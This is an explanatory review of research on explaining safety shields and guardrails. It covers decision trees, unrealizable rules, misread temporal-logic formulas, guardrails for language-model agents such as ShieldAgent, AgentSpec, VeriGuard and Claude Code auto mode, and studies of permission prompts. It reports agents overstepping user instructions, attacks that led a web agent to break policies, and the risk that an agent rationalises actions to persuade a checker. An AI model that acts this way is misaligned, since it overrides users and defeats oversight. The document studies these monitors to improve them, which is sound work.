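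It is hard to say in general how much permissiveness designers must give up to make a shield readable. In the two cruise control trees, the loss ranges from nearly all permissiveness with 3 nodes to none with 11. The 11-node tree depended on experts who knew the right equations. Without such experts, designers could simplify selectively. The interface of *dtControl 2.0* lets a user build a simplified tree and then rebuild the important parts to permit more actions. This might suit an operator who needs a simple rule in most situations and is willing to study a few complicated ones. A fair test would have to compare operators using the exact shield with operators using the simplified one, and count needless blocks as well as correct predictions.

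Rieder and colleagues also want to try using generative AI to make their explanations accessible to non-specialists, which would leave the shield itself unchanged. A sentence such as "if you keep your speed now, you will not be able to stop in time" is easier to understand than an execution tree. However, a language model's description of a tree is not guaranteed to be as exact as the tree. The model could leave out the probability or add a plausible reason that played no part in the computation, and an operator who sees only the sentence could not tell. Someone would have to check the text against the tree.

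### Shields that change or remember

Research on shields in 2026 seems to have focused on computing them rather than explaining them, and some of the new designs would be harder to represent as decision trees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the model and the real environment that caused the highway crashes. Its method does not need to know the transition probabilities in advance. It learns the ones that matter for safety from data and accounts for the remaining uncertainty. The resulting shield is safe in the real environment with high confidence, both during and after learning, and it restricts the agent less as the data improve.

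A level 1 tree built before the agent starts would soon be out of date for such a shield. The shield might block an action on Monday and permit it in the same state on Friday. Questions about distance or speed cannot explain the difference, which arises because the system had too little data on Monday. An operator might find that reason easy to understand, but none of the three levels includes it.

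The history-dependent shields of Heck and colleagues are also difficult to explain this way, because the more permissive ones can require large sets of pairs, each made up of an action and the whole history before it. The same state may then be safe after one history and critical after another, so it no longer fits into just one of the four classes. If a short summary of the history is enough, designers can add it to the state, as Ashok and colleagues note for controllers with finite memory, and build the tree from the enlarged table. The operator would then see questions about both what the agent has already done and where it is.

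For ordinary shields, the practical obstacles are getting smaller. The software by Pranger and Könighofer computes the risk of every action in every state when it builds a shield, and the level 1 and level 2 trees need those numbers. To show the trees to operators, researchers would mainly have to find good predicates and recruit the operators.

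## Explaining the safety rule itself

Rieder and colleagues use decision trees to show how a shield applies its safety rule, but they do not examine the rule itself, which can be faulty. A rule may demand something that no shield could deliver, a fault that software can detect and explain. A rule may also be enforceable but fail to express what the people who wrote it meant. A person has to read the rule to find this kind of fault, and people have done this badly in experiments.

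### Rules that no shield can enforce

A shield can guarantee a safety rule only if the agent can win the safety game. If the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, logicians call the rule unrealizable. Existing tools can compute the environment's winning strategy, but they present it as a diagram of states and transitions that quickly becomes too large to read. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead searches for a short series of events ending in a violation. The method is for shields that deal with numbers, such as positions, that can take infinitely many values.

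Their simplest example involves two whole numbers. At each step the environment chooses x, and then the system, meaning the agent with its shield, chooses y. Two requirements must always hold:

- If x is below 2, then y must be above 1 at the next step.
- If x is 2 or more, then y must be below x at the same step.

Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, but the environment can make them conflict by choosing x = 1 and then x = 2. Now y must be above 1 because x was 1, and below 2 because x is 2, and no whole number is both. The explanation is just the sequence "1, then 2", which can also help the developer find a repair. For instance, if y could be a fraction, a system that always chose 1.5 would never break the rule.

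The software finds this explanation by considering longer and longer games. For a game of one step, it asks whether some value of x makes every value of y a violation, and it treats requirements about later steps as met. No such x exists, since the system can always choose a y below x. The software then asks about two steps:

∃ x₀, x₁ ∀ y₀, y₁: the rule fails at step 0 or step 1

In words, the question is whether there are two values of x for which every possible pair of responses breaks the rule. The values 1 and 2 meet this condition, so the search stops. No shorter explanation of this kind exists, because the search has already ruled out one step. Other pairs, such as 0 and 2, would also work. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a developer may prefer 1 and 2 when x is a physical quantity, because a smaller jump is more realistic.

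The explanation "1, then 2" is unconditional, meaning that this fixed sequence of moves by the environment leads to a violation whatever the system does. In a conditional explanation, the environment's later moves depend on what the system has done. Another rule in the paper has an unconditional explanation that takes four steps and a conditional one that takes only two. In the conditional one, the environment plays 7, then plays 10 if the system answered with a negative number and 18 if it didn't. The bounded search therefore finds the shortest explanation of the kind the developer asked for, which may not be the shortest overall.

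The paper measures the quality of an explanation by its number of steps and by how often the environment has to look at earlier moves, with lower numbers being better. An explanation with two steps and no looks is therefore better than one with four steps and one look. But the measure does not rank four steps without a look against two steps with one, and Rodríguez and colleagues leave that choice open, partly because the two explanations may reveal different faults. The measure seems sensible, but it describes the form of an explanation, and nobody has checked whether it predicts what developers find easy to understand.

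Searching for an unconditional explanation is much faster than searching for a conditional one. But some unenforceable rules have no unconditional explanation, so a failed search does not show that a rule is enforceable. The conditional search will eventually find an explanation for every unenforceable safety rule. On the paper's industrial benchmarks, the faster version of the method searched 100 steps for an unconditional explanation in 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. Searching 10 steps for a conditional one took 6 to 89 minutes. Ten steps may be too few, since a rule with one deadline of 0.2 seconds and another of 20 seconds needs 100.

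### A drone that the wind can always beat

The paper's main example is a drone that must reach a goal without entering four round danger zones. At each step, the drone can move up to 0.5 units along each axis, and the wind can push it by up to 0.6. The rule allows the drone to be inside a zone for at most one step in any five. The developers train the drone, write the rule, and find that no shield can enforce it.

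The unconditional explanation shows a wind that drives the drone into an obstacle no matter how it flies. This can happen where two of the zones overlap and leave a notch between them. If the drone is in that notch, 0.25 units from the innermost point, and the wind blows straight into the notch at full strength, the drone loses 0.1 units per step even at full power. Moving sideways only brings it closer to one of the zones. The drone is inside a zone at the third step and still inside at the fourth, which breaks the rule.

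In the conditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone off course, the drone recovers, and then a stronger gust from the other side causes a collision. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the developer can learn from the steady wind that the turbulence is too strong, and from the gust that the specification unrealistically lets the wind reverse from one step to the next. In both cases, they propose restricting what the environment may do until a shield exists.

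This is the right repair if real wind never behaves that way. If it sometimes does, the developer has made the rule enforceable by assuming that a real danger doesn't exist, and the shield's guarantee will fail when that wind occurs. A more powerful drone or a route that avoids the notch would then be better. The developer can't determine from the explanation which case applies, but can use it to identify exactly what to find out about the wind.

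This kind of explanation is for developers, before deployment. No shield exists yet, so there are no blocked actions to explain to an operator. Operators may still need to know about the repair later, for instance that the shield assumes a wind of at most 0.4. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that "1, then 2" is much easier to understand than the diagram of the environment's full strategy. That is hard to dispute for their examples, although they did not test it on developers.

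### One rule and two misreadings

Even when a rule can be enforced, somebody has to check that it is the right rule. Researchers often assume that people can do this because formal rules are precise. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, recommends signal temporal logic (STL), and is one of many papers to mention that STL formulas are easy to convert into natural language. STL covers measured quantities and time limits, so a rule might require the distance to stay above 5 metres for the next ten seconds. The simpler linear temporal logic (LTL) deals only with the order of steps.

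Here is a short rule in LTL for a car that has stopped behind an obstacle:

braking U clear

U stands for "until". The rule means that the path clears at some point and the car brakes at every step before then. A common misreading leaves out the requirement that the path clear, so braking forever would comply even if the path never cleared. Another misreading adds a requirement that the car stop braking once the path is clear. The table shows how the readings differ.

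| What happens | Correct reading | Path need not clear | Braking must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path clears and the car stops braking | complies | complies | complies |
| The path never clears and the car brakes forever | violates | complies | violates |
| The path clears and the car keeps braking | complies | complies | violates |

A car's designer very probably wants the version that does not require the path to clear. The car cannot control the obstacle, so the rule as written is broken if the obstacle never moves. Misunderstanding a single letter can therefore produce a rule that no shield can enforce. The bounded search would not reveal the mistake, because however many steps it checks, the path might still clear later.

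Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues documented both misreadings in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and the audience, some of whom knew the logic, didn't notice. They developed their questions with 90 students, then surveyed 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 forgot at least once that "A until B" requires B to happen eventually. Two of the researchers made the same mistake.

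Writing rules was harder than reading them. The students in the larger group mistranslated 23% of formulas into English and 47% of English sentences into formulas. For the researchers, the figures were 15% and 28%. The most common error in writing was to omit "always". Without "always" in front, the rule "if the obstacle is near, brake at the next step" applies only to the first moment of the journey, so a shield enforcing it would not make the car brake for obstacles it meets later.

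A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), added runs that end, such as a flight that lasts until the battery is empty. The last step of such a run has no next step, so any requirement of the form "at the next step, no collision" fails there. If a designer puts "always" in front of that requirement, every finite flight breaks the rule. People who had attended a symposium on this logic, or worked with attendees, made mistakes in about a third of the formulas they wrote.

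### Judging whether a rule is safe

These surveys tested short formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something closer to a developer's real task of deciding whether a rule prevents every bad outcome. The researchers first examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable. None of the papers had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret the results.

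They then recruited 62 adults, mostly from the general public but including researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each person saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without coming too close to stationary red robots. Each case showed a map and an STL rule for the blue robot. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. Each rule appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

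On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants strongly favored that answer. They usually judged valid rules correctly but usually misjudged rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This habit is dangerous in safety work because a single losing plan makes a rule unsafe.

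The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). These experts were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. An expert's confidence in a rule they have read is therefore weak evidence that the rule is safe.

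The researchers acknowledge that the setting was artificial. Participants were new to the game, had little at stake and knew nothing about how often the rules were valid. Engineers who know their own system might do better. But these rules contained 17 to 49 symbols and the opponents stood still, and most real robots need more complicated rules.

### Translation, examples and training

Formal rules can be translated so that people don't have to read raw logic, and Siu and colleagues tested whether this helps. Participants liked a text format that replaced every symbol with English words best, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy, which shows that people can prefer a format without understanding more through it. Decision trees didn't help significantly either. Those trees represented whole rules about sequences of events, while the trees of Rieder and colleagues sort individual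 situations, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

A precise formula can still be hard to read. Because it is precise, any given run either complies or doesn't, so researchers can count the errors readers make. But even after the symbols are translated into words, readers still have to work out which runs comply, and there may be infinitely many of them.

English words used in a formula can also mislead people who expect their ordinary meanings. One of the tools that Greenman and colleagues taught used the word "after" for "at the next step". Some students wrote it between two clauses, as in ordinary English, and the tool accepted their formulas but gave them a different meaning. Replacing the word with "next state" seems to have helped. English sentences can also be ambiguous when people translate them into formulas. "Blue will turn on" may mean that the blue light is on now or later,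 or that it switches from off to on. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) and *ReasonSTL* (2026) address automatic translation from natural language into STL. People make the most mistakes when translating in this direction, and automating it could be useful for rules drawn from policy documents. However, automatic translation can't determine which meaning the writer intended, and someone still has to check the resulting formula.

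Examples are more promising in principle, because a person can judge a concrete event without knowing any logic. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) had people produce their own examples. The study used a similar game with longer rules and only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group just judged ten rules. Two other groups first drew paths for the robot, either three winning paths that obeyed the rule or one losing path that also obeyed it. In one of these two groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

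The group that drew nothing got 62% right, the group that drew paths 66%, and the group that also got feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to 36 without feedback and 40 with it. After the researchers excluded eight participants who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But even 67% would be far too low for approving safety rules. No group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

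The paths suggest why the exercise didn't help more. People who wrongly approved an unsafe rule were especially likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but their paths showed only that the robot could win. One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is also the idea behind the safety game.

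Software is better than people at this kind of search, so it would make sense to divide the work. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate borderline cases, runs that only just obey the rule, and show them to a person, who would only have to recognise the bad ones. This could work even when nobody has written down what counts as bad, as is usual when a rule is incomplete. The "1, then 2" of Rodríguez and colleagues is a similar example, but it exposes a rule that is too strict, whereas these borderline cases would expose one that is too lax. The experiment did not test whether people judge rules better with such examples.

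The evidence on training is mixed. In the follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, students on a course about temporal logic and autonomous agents got 92% of the answers right on an LTL test after one lecture. Students on an embedded systems course, which had little time for the subject, got about 64% right on nearly the same test after a reading assignment and a lecture. People can evidently learn to handle short formulas well, but the two groups had chosen different courses and probably differed in background, so the gap can't be attributed to teaching alone. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes work on turning the catalogue of misconceptions into a tutor, and opens with the question of whether "x until y" requires x to stop.

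An operator who wants to know why a shield blocked one action has an easier task than a developer who must approve the whole rule. In all five groups of the follow-up study, people made the fewest mistakes when they judged whether a single run obeyed a formula. The symposium group got 8% of those questions wrong, compared with 20% when they described formulas and 34% when they wrote them. Showing the operator a predicted run that breaks the rule, as the execution trees of Rieder and colleagues do, is therefore likely to work better than showing the rule alone. The operator could then understand the block but still be unable to tell whether the rule is a good one.

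## Reasons given by shields for language-model agents

A system needs a world model to show an operator a predicted run that breaks a rule. Agents built on language models seldom have one. They browse websites, write and run code, send email and edit files, and nobody can list every state that a company's file server might be in, let alone give each transition a probability. Most runtime checks on these agents, known as guardrails, therefore compare the proposed action, and often the steps before it, with written rules instead of computing how likely the action is to lead to harm later.

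A shield's rules usually start as prose in a company handbook, a regulation or a user's instructions. Someone has to turn that prose into a check that a program can run, then establish the facts the check depends on, such as whether a file is confidential. Language models now do much of this work. The explanation for a block can be as short as the name of a rule, but it can differ from the real reason at several points in this process.

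### From a handbook to a verdict

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, presented a guardrail of this kind at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It prepares its rules in advance. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, reads the policy documents and copies out each passage that restricts behaviour, with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the source. It then translates the passages into linear temporal logic. The handbook of the software company GitLab, for instance, forbids users to delete confidential information without authorisation, which becomes:

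(the data is confidential AND the user is not authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete the data

Some first translations are too vague to check, so GPT-4o rewrites conditions that nobody could observe, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. Human experts may then correct the result. They would have reason to check it closely, because the paper's appendix gives a nonstandard definition of "A until B". It requires A to hold through the step at which B first becomes true, while the standard definition requires A to hold only before that step.

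The system groups the finished rules by type of action, so that a deletion calls up only the rules that bear on deletions. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent does the following:

1. It identifies the type of action and retrieves the matching group of rules.
2. It plans how to find out whether each condition in those rules holds, using successful plans for similar actions as examples.
3. It carries out the plan by searching the agent's history, putting yes-or-no questions to a small specialised model and calling content-moderation services.
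4. It generates and runs code that checks each rule against the answers.
5. It combines the results into a verdict, and returns this with a list of the violated rules and an explanation in prose.

A violated rule does not automatically lead to a block, because each rule has a weight that the system has learned from labelled examples. A formula turns the weights of the rules that hold into a probability, once for the case where the agent acts and once for the case where it doesn't. The guardrail permits the action if

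P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ margin

where users set the margin. Suppose that deleting a file breaks one rule with a weight of 2, and that leaving it alone breaks none. The odds are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, against deleting. If these are the only two options, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference is −0.76. With a margin of −0.1, the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the broken rule had a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the deletion would go ahead.

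These probabilities measure how well an action fits the rules, so an explanation that called them the chance of harm would be wrong. The list of violated rules can also mislead. If a deletion breaks both the heavy rule and the light one, the list includes both, even though breaking the light one alone would not have caused a block.

### What is formally checked

Only the comparison of each rule with the answers is formal. Once the system has settled whether the data is confidential and whether the user is authorised, code can establish whether the rule is kept or broken. The rest depends largely on language models: whether the rule captures the policy, whether this file really is confidential, and whether something the user said earlier counts as authorisation. A model also writes the checking code. The published algorithm returns a prose explanation but has no step that produces it, so presumably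 a model writes that too. The decision trees of Rieder and colleagues, by contrast, match their shield's verdict in every state.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 3,110 recorded runs by a web agent in six environments, including a shop, a forum and GitLab. In half of the runs, the agent complied with every policy. In the other half, attacks on its memory or on the pages it visited had led it to break at least one. The table gives averages over the two kinds of attack. One comparison method gives GPT-4o the whole policy in a single prompt, another uses a separate prompt for each rule, and GuardAgent is an earlier guardrail built on a language model.

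| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Violated rules found | GPT-4o queries per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 75% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 82% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent scores best on every measure except cost, where the single prompt is much cheaper. It leads GuardAgent by about 8 points, somewhat less than the 11.3% in the paper's abstract.

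With a single prompt, GPT-4o reached the right verdict in three quarters of the runs but found fewer than a third of the violated rules. A model can evidently detect a violation without being able to name the rule. ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules, but that figure doesn't count rules it cited by mistake, and nobody scored the prose explanations.

The researchers also attached the guardrail to a working agent and gave the agent feedback after each step. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps website. Chen and colleagues treat this as a test of, among other things, how clear the explanations are. However, the reader was a language model, and explanations that help a language model revise its plan may not help a person judge whether a block was justified.

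### What the user is shown

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) relies less on a model's judgement. It is a small programming language in which people can write their own rules. Each rule has a name, a triggering event, one or more conditions and a response. For example, the rule "inspect_transfer" runs before a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average.

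When such a rule fires, it is the whole reason for the intervention, so naming it is faithful. But the name may suggest more than the rule checks. A condition called "request_untrusted_source" only checks whether a web address is missing from a list of approved sites. Wang and colleagues also had a language model write rules from short guidelines, and its rule against pouring liquids unsafely banned all pouring. If that rule stopped a household robot from watering a plant, its name would identify the rule that fired but wrongly suggest that something was in danger.

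In the tests on a coding agent, the authors played the part of the user and inspected the 333 programs that the rules had flagged. They judged 58 to be harmless and let them through. These 58 were all of the flagged programs in four categories of risk. A user who noticed such a pattern could learn which rules tend to raise false alarms, which would be much harder if the prompt only asked for approval.

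Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) add a proof in *VeriGuard*. A language model turns a request such as "never email people outside the company" into a short program and a list of constraints, and a verification tool proves that the program satisfies the constraints. But the model also writes the constraints, and at runtime a model reads the agent's output and fills in the values the program needs, such as an email's recipients. They acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the user's check of the constraints. When they added the system's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof, so their benchmark can't show how much the proof improves security.

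They also compared ways of responding to a violation. The figures are for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task and send a notification explaining why | 0% | 0% |
| Halt the offending tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent which policy it broke, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
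| Halt the call and tell the agent which policy it broke | 0% | 63.3% |

Naming the policy is clearly useful to the agent, since combining it with a halt raises completed tasks from 44.6% to 63.3%. Under the best-performing response, however, the agent receives this information and the user does not. Miculicich and colleagues describe an explanatory notification for only one response, and agents complete no tasks under it. In designs like this, a user may never learn that the guardrail blocked anything.

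### Two explanations for one blocked deletion

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent proposes to delete a folder named "Q3". A guardrail blocks this because a rule forbids deleting financial records less than seven years old without the finance department's approval. The system could cite the rule and the values that made it apply:

> Blocked under records policy, section 4. Financial record: yes. Age: 2 years. Approval from finance: none found.

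Or it could pass the verdict to a language model and ask for a friendly explanation:

> I haven't deleted this folder because your colleagues may still need it, and the files could not be recovered.

The guardrail never checked whether colleagues use the folder or whether a backup exists. The second text is still plausible, and many people would probably find it more helpful. But a user who has a backup and has checked with colleagues would reasonably conclude from it that the block was unnecessary, override it and break the records policy. The first text would have sent the same user to the finance department.

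Now suppose the folder contains holiday photos. A user who reads the first text sees at once that "Financial record: yes" is false and has a good reason to override the block. A user who reads the second may well accept the block, since nothing in that text reveals the mistake. The citation helps in both cases because the user can compare it with what they know.

A citation accurately reflects the check but doesn't show how a model decided that the folder was a financial record. If the user asks, the system may only be able to offer more generated text. Such text can still help by restating the citation in plainer words, as long as the citation stays visible beside it.

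Anthropic, an AI company, uses a design that falls between the two. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model first answers yes or no, and it reviews the action again only if it flagged it, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. The agent receives the reason for a block and tries a safer route, and a person steps in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because the model writes its reasoning before the final verdict, the reasoning can influence that verdict, unlike a justification written afterwards, but the text may still omit what actually decided the matter. Most permitted actions have no written reasoning.

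Auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Users could judge whether they had consented better than any classifier could, if the system showed them what it had taken as consent.

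Anthropic also withholds the agent's prose from the checking model so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision by rationalising an action. A person who reads the agent's account of its action in a permission prompt is not protected from such persuasion.

### Who reads the prompts

Without an automatic check, the usual safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each action. Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

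A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. But in an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

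The company published these figures in support of a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The article also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers or auto mode rejected, so readers can't tell which was better at separating good commands from bad ones. Still, 910 people approved something they should have stopped, and the decline over a session suggests that fewer people would read even a perfect explanation as the number of prompts grows.

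The content of the prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A prompt that gives only the name of a rule doesn't directly tell them any of this.

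*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better evidence leads to better decisions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

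The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four prompt designs, 20 to each. Each volunteer decided on six legitimate and six forbidden actions. The most detailed design quoted the user's original restriction, took the details of the action from a trusted record and stated the combined effect in one sentence, with links to the events behind it.

| Prompt | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
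|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

From the first design to the last, approvals of forbidden actions fell by 31 points and approvals of legitimate ones by only 6, so the volunteers became better at telling the two apart rather than just more cautious. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 points has a 95% interval that runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers wrongly approved 7 out of 30 with each of the last two designs. The analysis was exploratory,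 and half the actions in the study were forbidden, a far higher share than real users would meet.

The prompts in this study never showed a guardrail's verdict, so the volunteers judged the agent's actions from evidence without having to decide whether to believe a guardrail. Hossain and colleagues warn that people could trust a confident but incorrect summary too much, and propose a follow-up with deliberately wrong summaries.

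A refusal with an explanation is closer to a shield's verdict with reasons. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses from an AI system that never refused to answer, refused occasionally or refused often. Some participants saw only the refusal, while others also read that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. These explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. They also did not consider the answers of a system that sometimes refused more accurate than those of one that never did.

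Explanations may therefore do little to increase goodwill toward a guardrail that blocks often, though refusing to answer a question is different from blocking an action under a policy, and satisfaction is different from reliance. No published experiment seems to have given people a guardrail's verdicts and reasons, including some deliberately wrong verdicts, and recorded which verdicts they overrode.

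## Laboratory studies of shields that explain themselves

Researchers have tested explanations on people using agents much simpler than those built on language models, such as robots that move around a grid. Two studies come closest to testing whether explaining a shield increases trust. One compares a robot with and without explanations but relies on participants' own ratings. The other tests what participants understood but gives all of them some kind of explanation. Participants did not decide whether to uphold or override a block in either study.

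### A shield that follows preferences

*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that enforces safety and takes account of the preferences of the person watching. A robot learns to reach a goal in a grid by moving up, down, left or right. Before it starts, the person places the goal and some obstacles and picks one of four preferences: pass obstacles clockwise, pass them anticlockwise, keep to the north of the map, or keep to the south.

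The robot uses Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the total reward it can expect after each action in each state. This estimate is called a Q-value. Each time the agent chooses an action, the shield does the following:

1. It lists the safe actions, which are those that do not lead to an unsafe state.
2. If the agent's action is not on the list, it picks a safe one at random.
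3. It looks up the action that the person would prefer in this state. If that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high as that of the current choice, the shield switches to it.
4. If the final action differs from the one the agent chose, the robot explains the change.

As described, the safety check covers only the next state and uses no probabilities. That is enough when obstacles stand still and the robot can stop at once, but it would not protect a car that needs several steps to brake.

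The condition on Q-values limits the influence of the preference. Suppose the person wants the robot to keep north, and in one cell the Q-values are 0.4 for north, 0.6 for east and 0.1 for west. The shield allows the robot to go east, but if the robot tries west in order to explore, the shield switches to north. When the robot picks the action with the highest Q-value, the preference can only break a tie, so preferences have most influence while the robot is still exploring. They helped or hurt learning depending on whether they led toward the goal. The robot collected rewards faster with the north and clockwise preferences than without a shield, and more slowly with the south and anticlockwise preferences.

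The explanations are contrastive, meaning they compare the action taken with one not taken. They follow the pattern "the robot selected x because if it had selected y", followed by a consequence. This pattern only partly suits cases where a shield replaces an action for safety. The robot can truthfully report that the rejected action would have made it hit an obstacle, but if the shield picked the new action at random, there is no reason for that particular choice.

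The paper's text and its algorithm also differ on when the robot explains itself. According to the text, the robot does so both when the shield changes an action and when it can't follow a person's preference. In the algorithm, it does so only when the shield changes an action. If an obstacle rules out the preferred move and the agent has already chosen a different, safe move, the shield changes nothing and the robot gives no explanation, even though the person may be wondering why it ignored their preference.

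### Ratings of four versions of the robot

Angelopoulos and colleagues recruited 26 people, aged 18 to 49, at the University of Naples Federico II. Each participant saw four versions of the robot in random order. One followed the participant's preference and explained its actions, one only followed the preference, one only explained, and one did neither. Participants stated a preference every time, even for the versions that ignored it. The paper mentions the shield only for the two versions that followed preferences. It is therefore unclear whether the other two had one, or what prompted the explanations in the version that only explained.

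Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how well they understood why the robot moved as it did (legibility), how well they understood what it would do next (predictability), and how far it behaved as expected (expectability). The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score. Participants also rated how safe and how comfortable they would feel interacting with the robot again, and how reliable they would consider it. The reliability rating is the closest to trust as an attitude. All of these ratings record impressions, and even the predictability rating did not require participants to predict the robot's moves.

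The researchers compared the versions in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the same people tend to rate one version higher than another. The table gives the p-values for the four pairs of versions that differ in only one feature. A dash means the paper reports no significant difference.

| Rating | Explanations added, preference followed | Explanations added, preference ignored | Preference followed, with explanations | Preference followed, no explanations |
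|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | – | – | 0.001 | – |
| Predictability | – | – | 0.002 | – |
| Expectability | 0.037 | – | 0.002 | – |
| Transparency (combined) | 0.036 | – | <0.001 | – |
| Perceived safety | 0.007 | – | 0.002 | – |
| Comfort | 0.039 | – | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Reliability | – | – | – | – |

When the robot ignored the preference, explanations made no significant difference to any of these ratings. The researchers had predicted that explanations alone would make the robot more transparent, but the results did not confirm this. The version that followed the preference and explained its actions scored highest on transparency, and participants rated it safer and more comfortable than the other three. The only significant difference in reliability ratings was between this version and the one that did neither (p = 0.020).

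A null result from 26 people is weak evidence that explanations have no effect. The researchers say they chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations with 85% power, but by a standard calculation, that would take about 145 people when comparing two versions. With 26, the test reliably detects only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

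The positive results for explanations are not very firm either. The researchers compared six pairs of versions on eleven scales, and they mention no correction for making 66 comparisons. They report 28 significant differences, far more than the three or so expected by chance, so the versions clearly differed in some ways. But correcting for the six comparisons on each scale lowers the significance threshold to about 0.008. Of the benefits from adding explanations to a robot that follows preferences, only the one for perceived safety (p = 0.007) meets that threshold.

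The strongest effect of explanations alone was negative. Participants rated the version of the robot that only explained as less sociable than each of the other three versions, including the one that did neither (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people felt disregarded when the robot gave reasons for its actions but ignored their wishes. This interpretation is speculative but plausible, and it could also apply to operators, since a shield that blocks what they want and then explains why puts them in a similar position.

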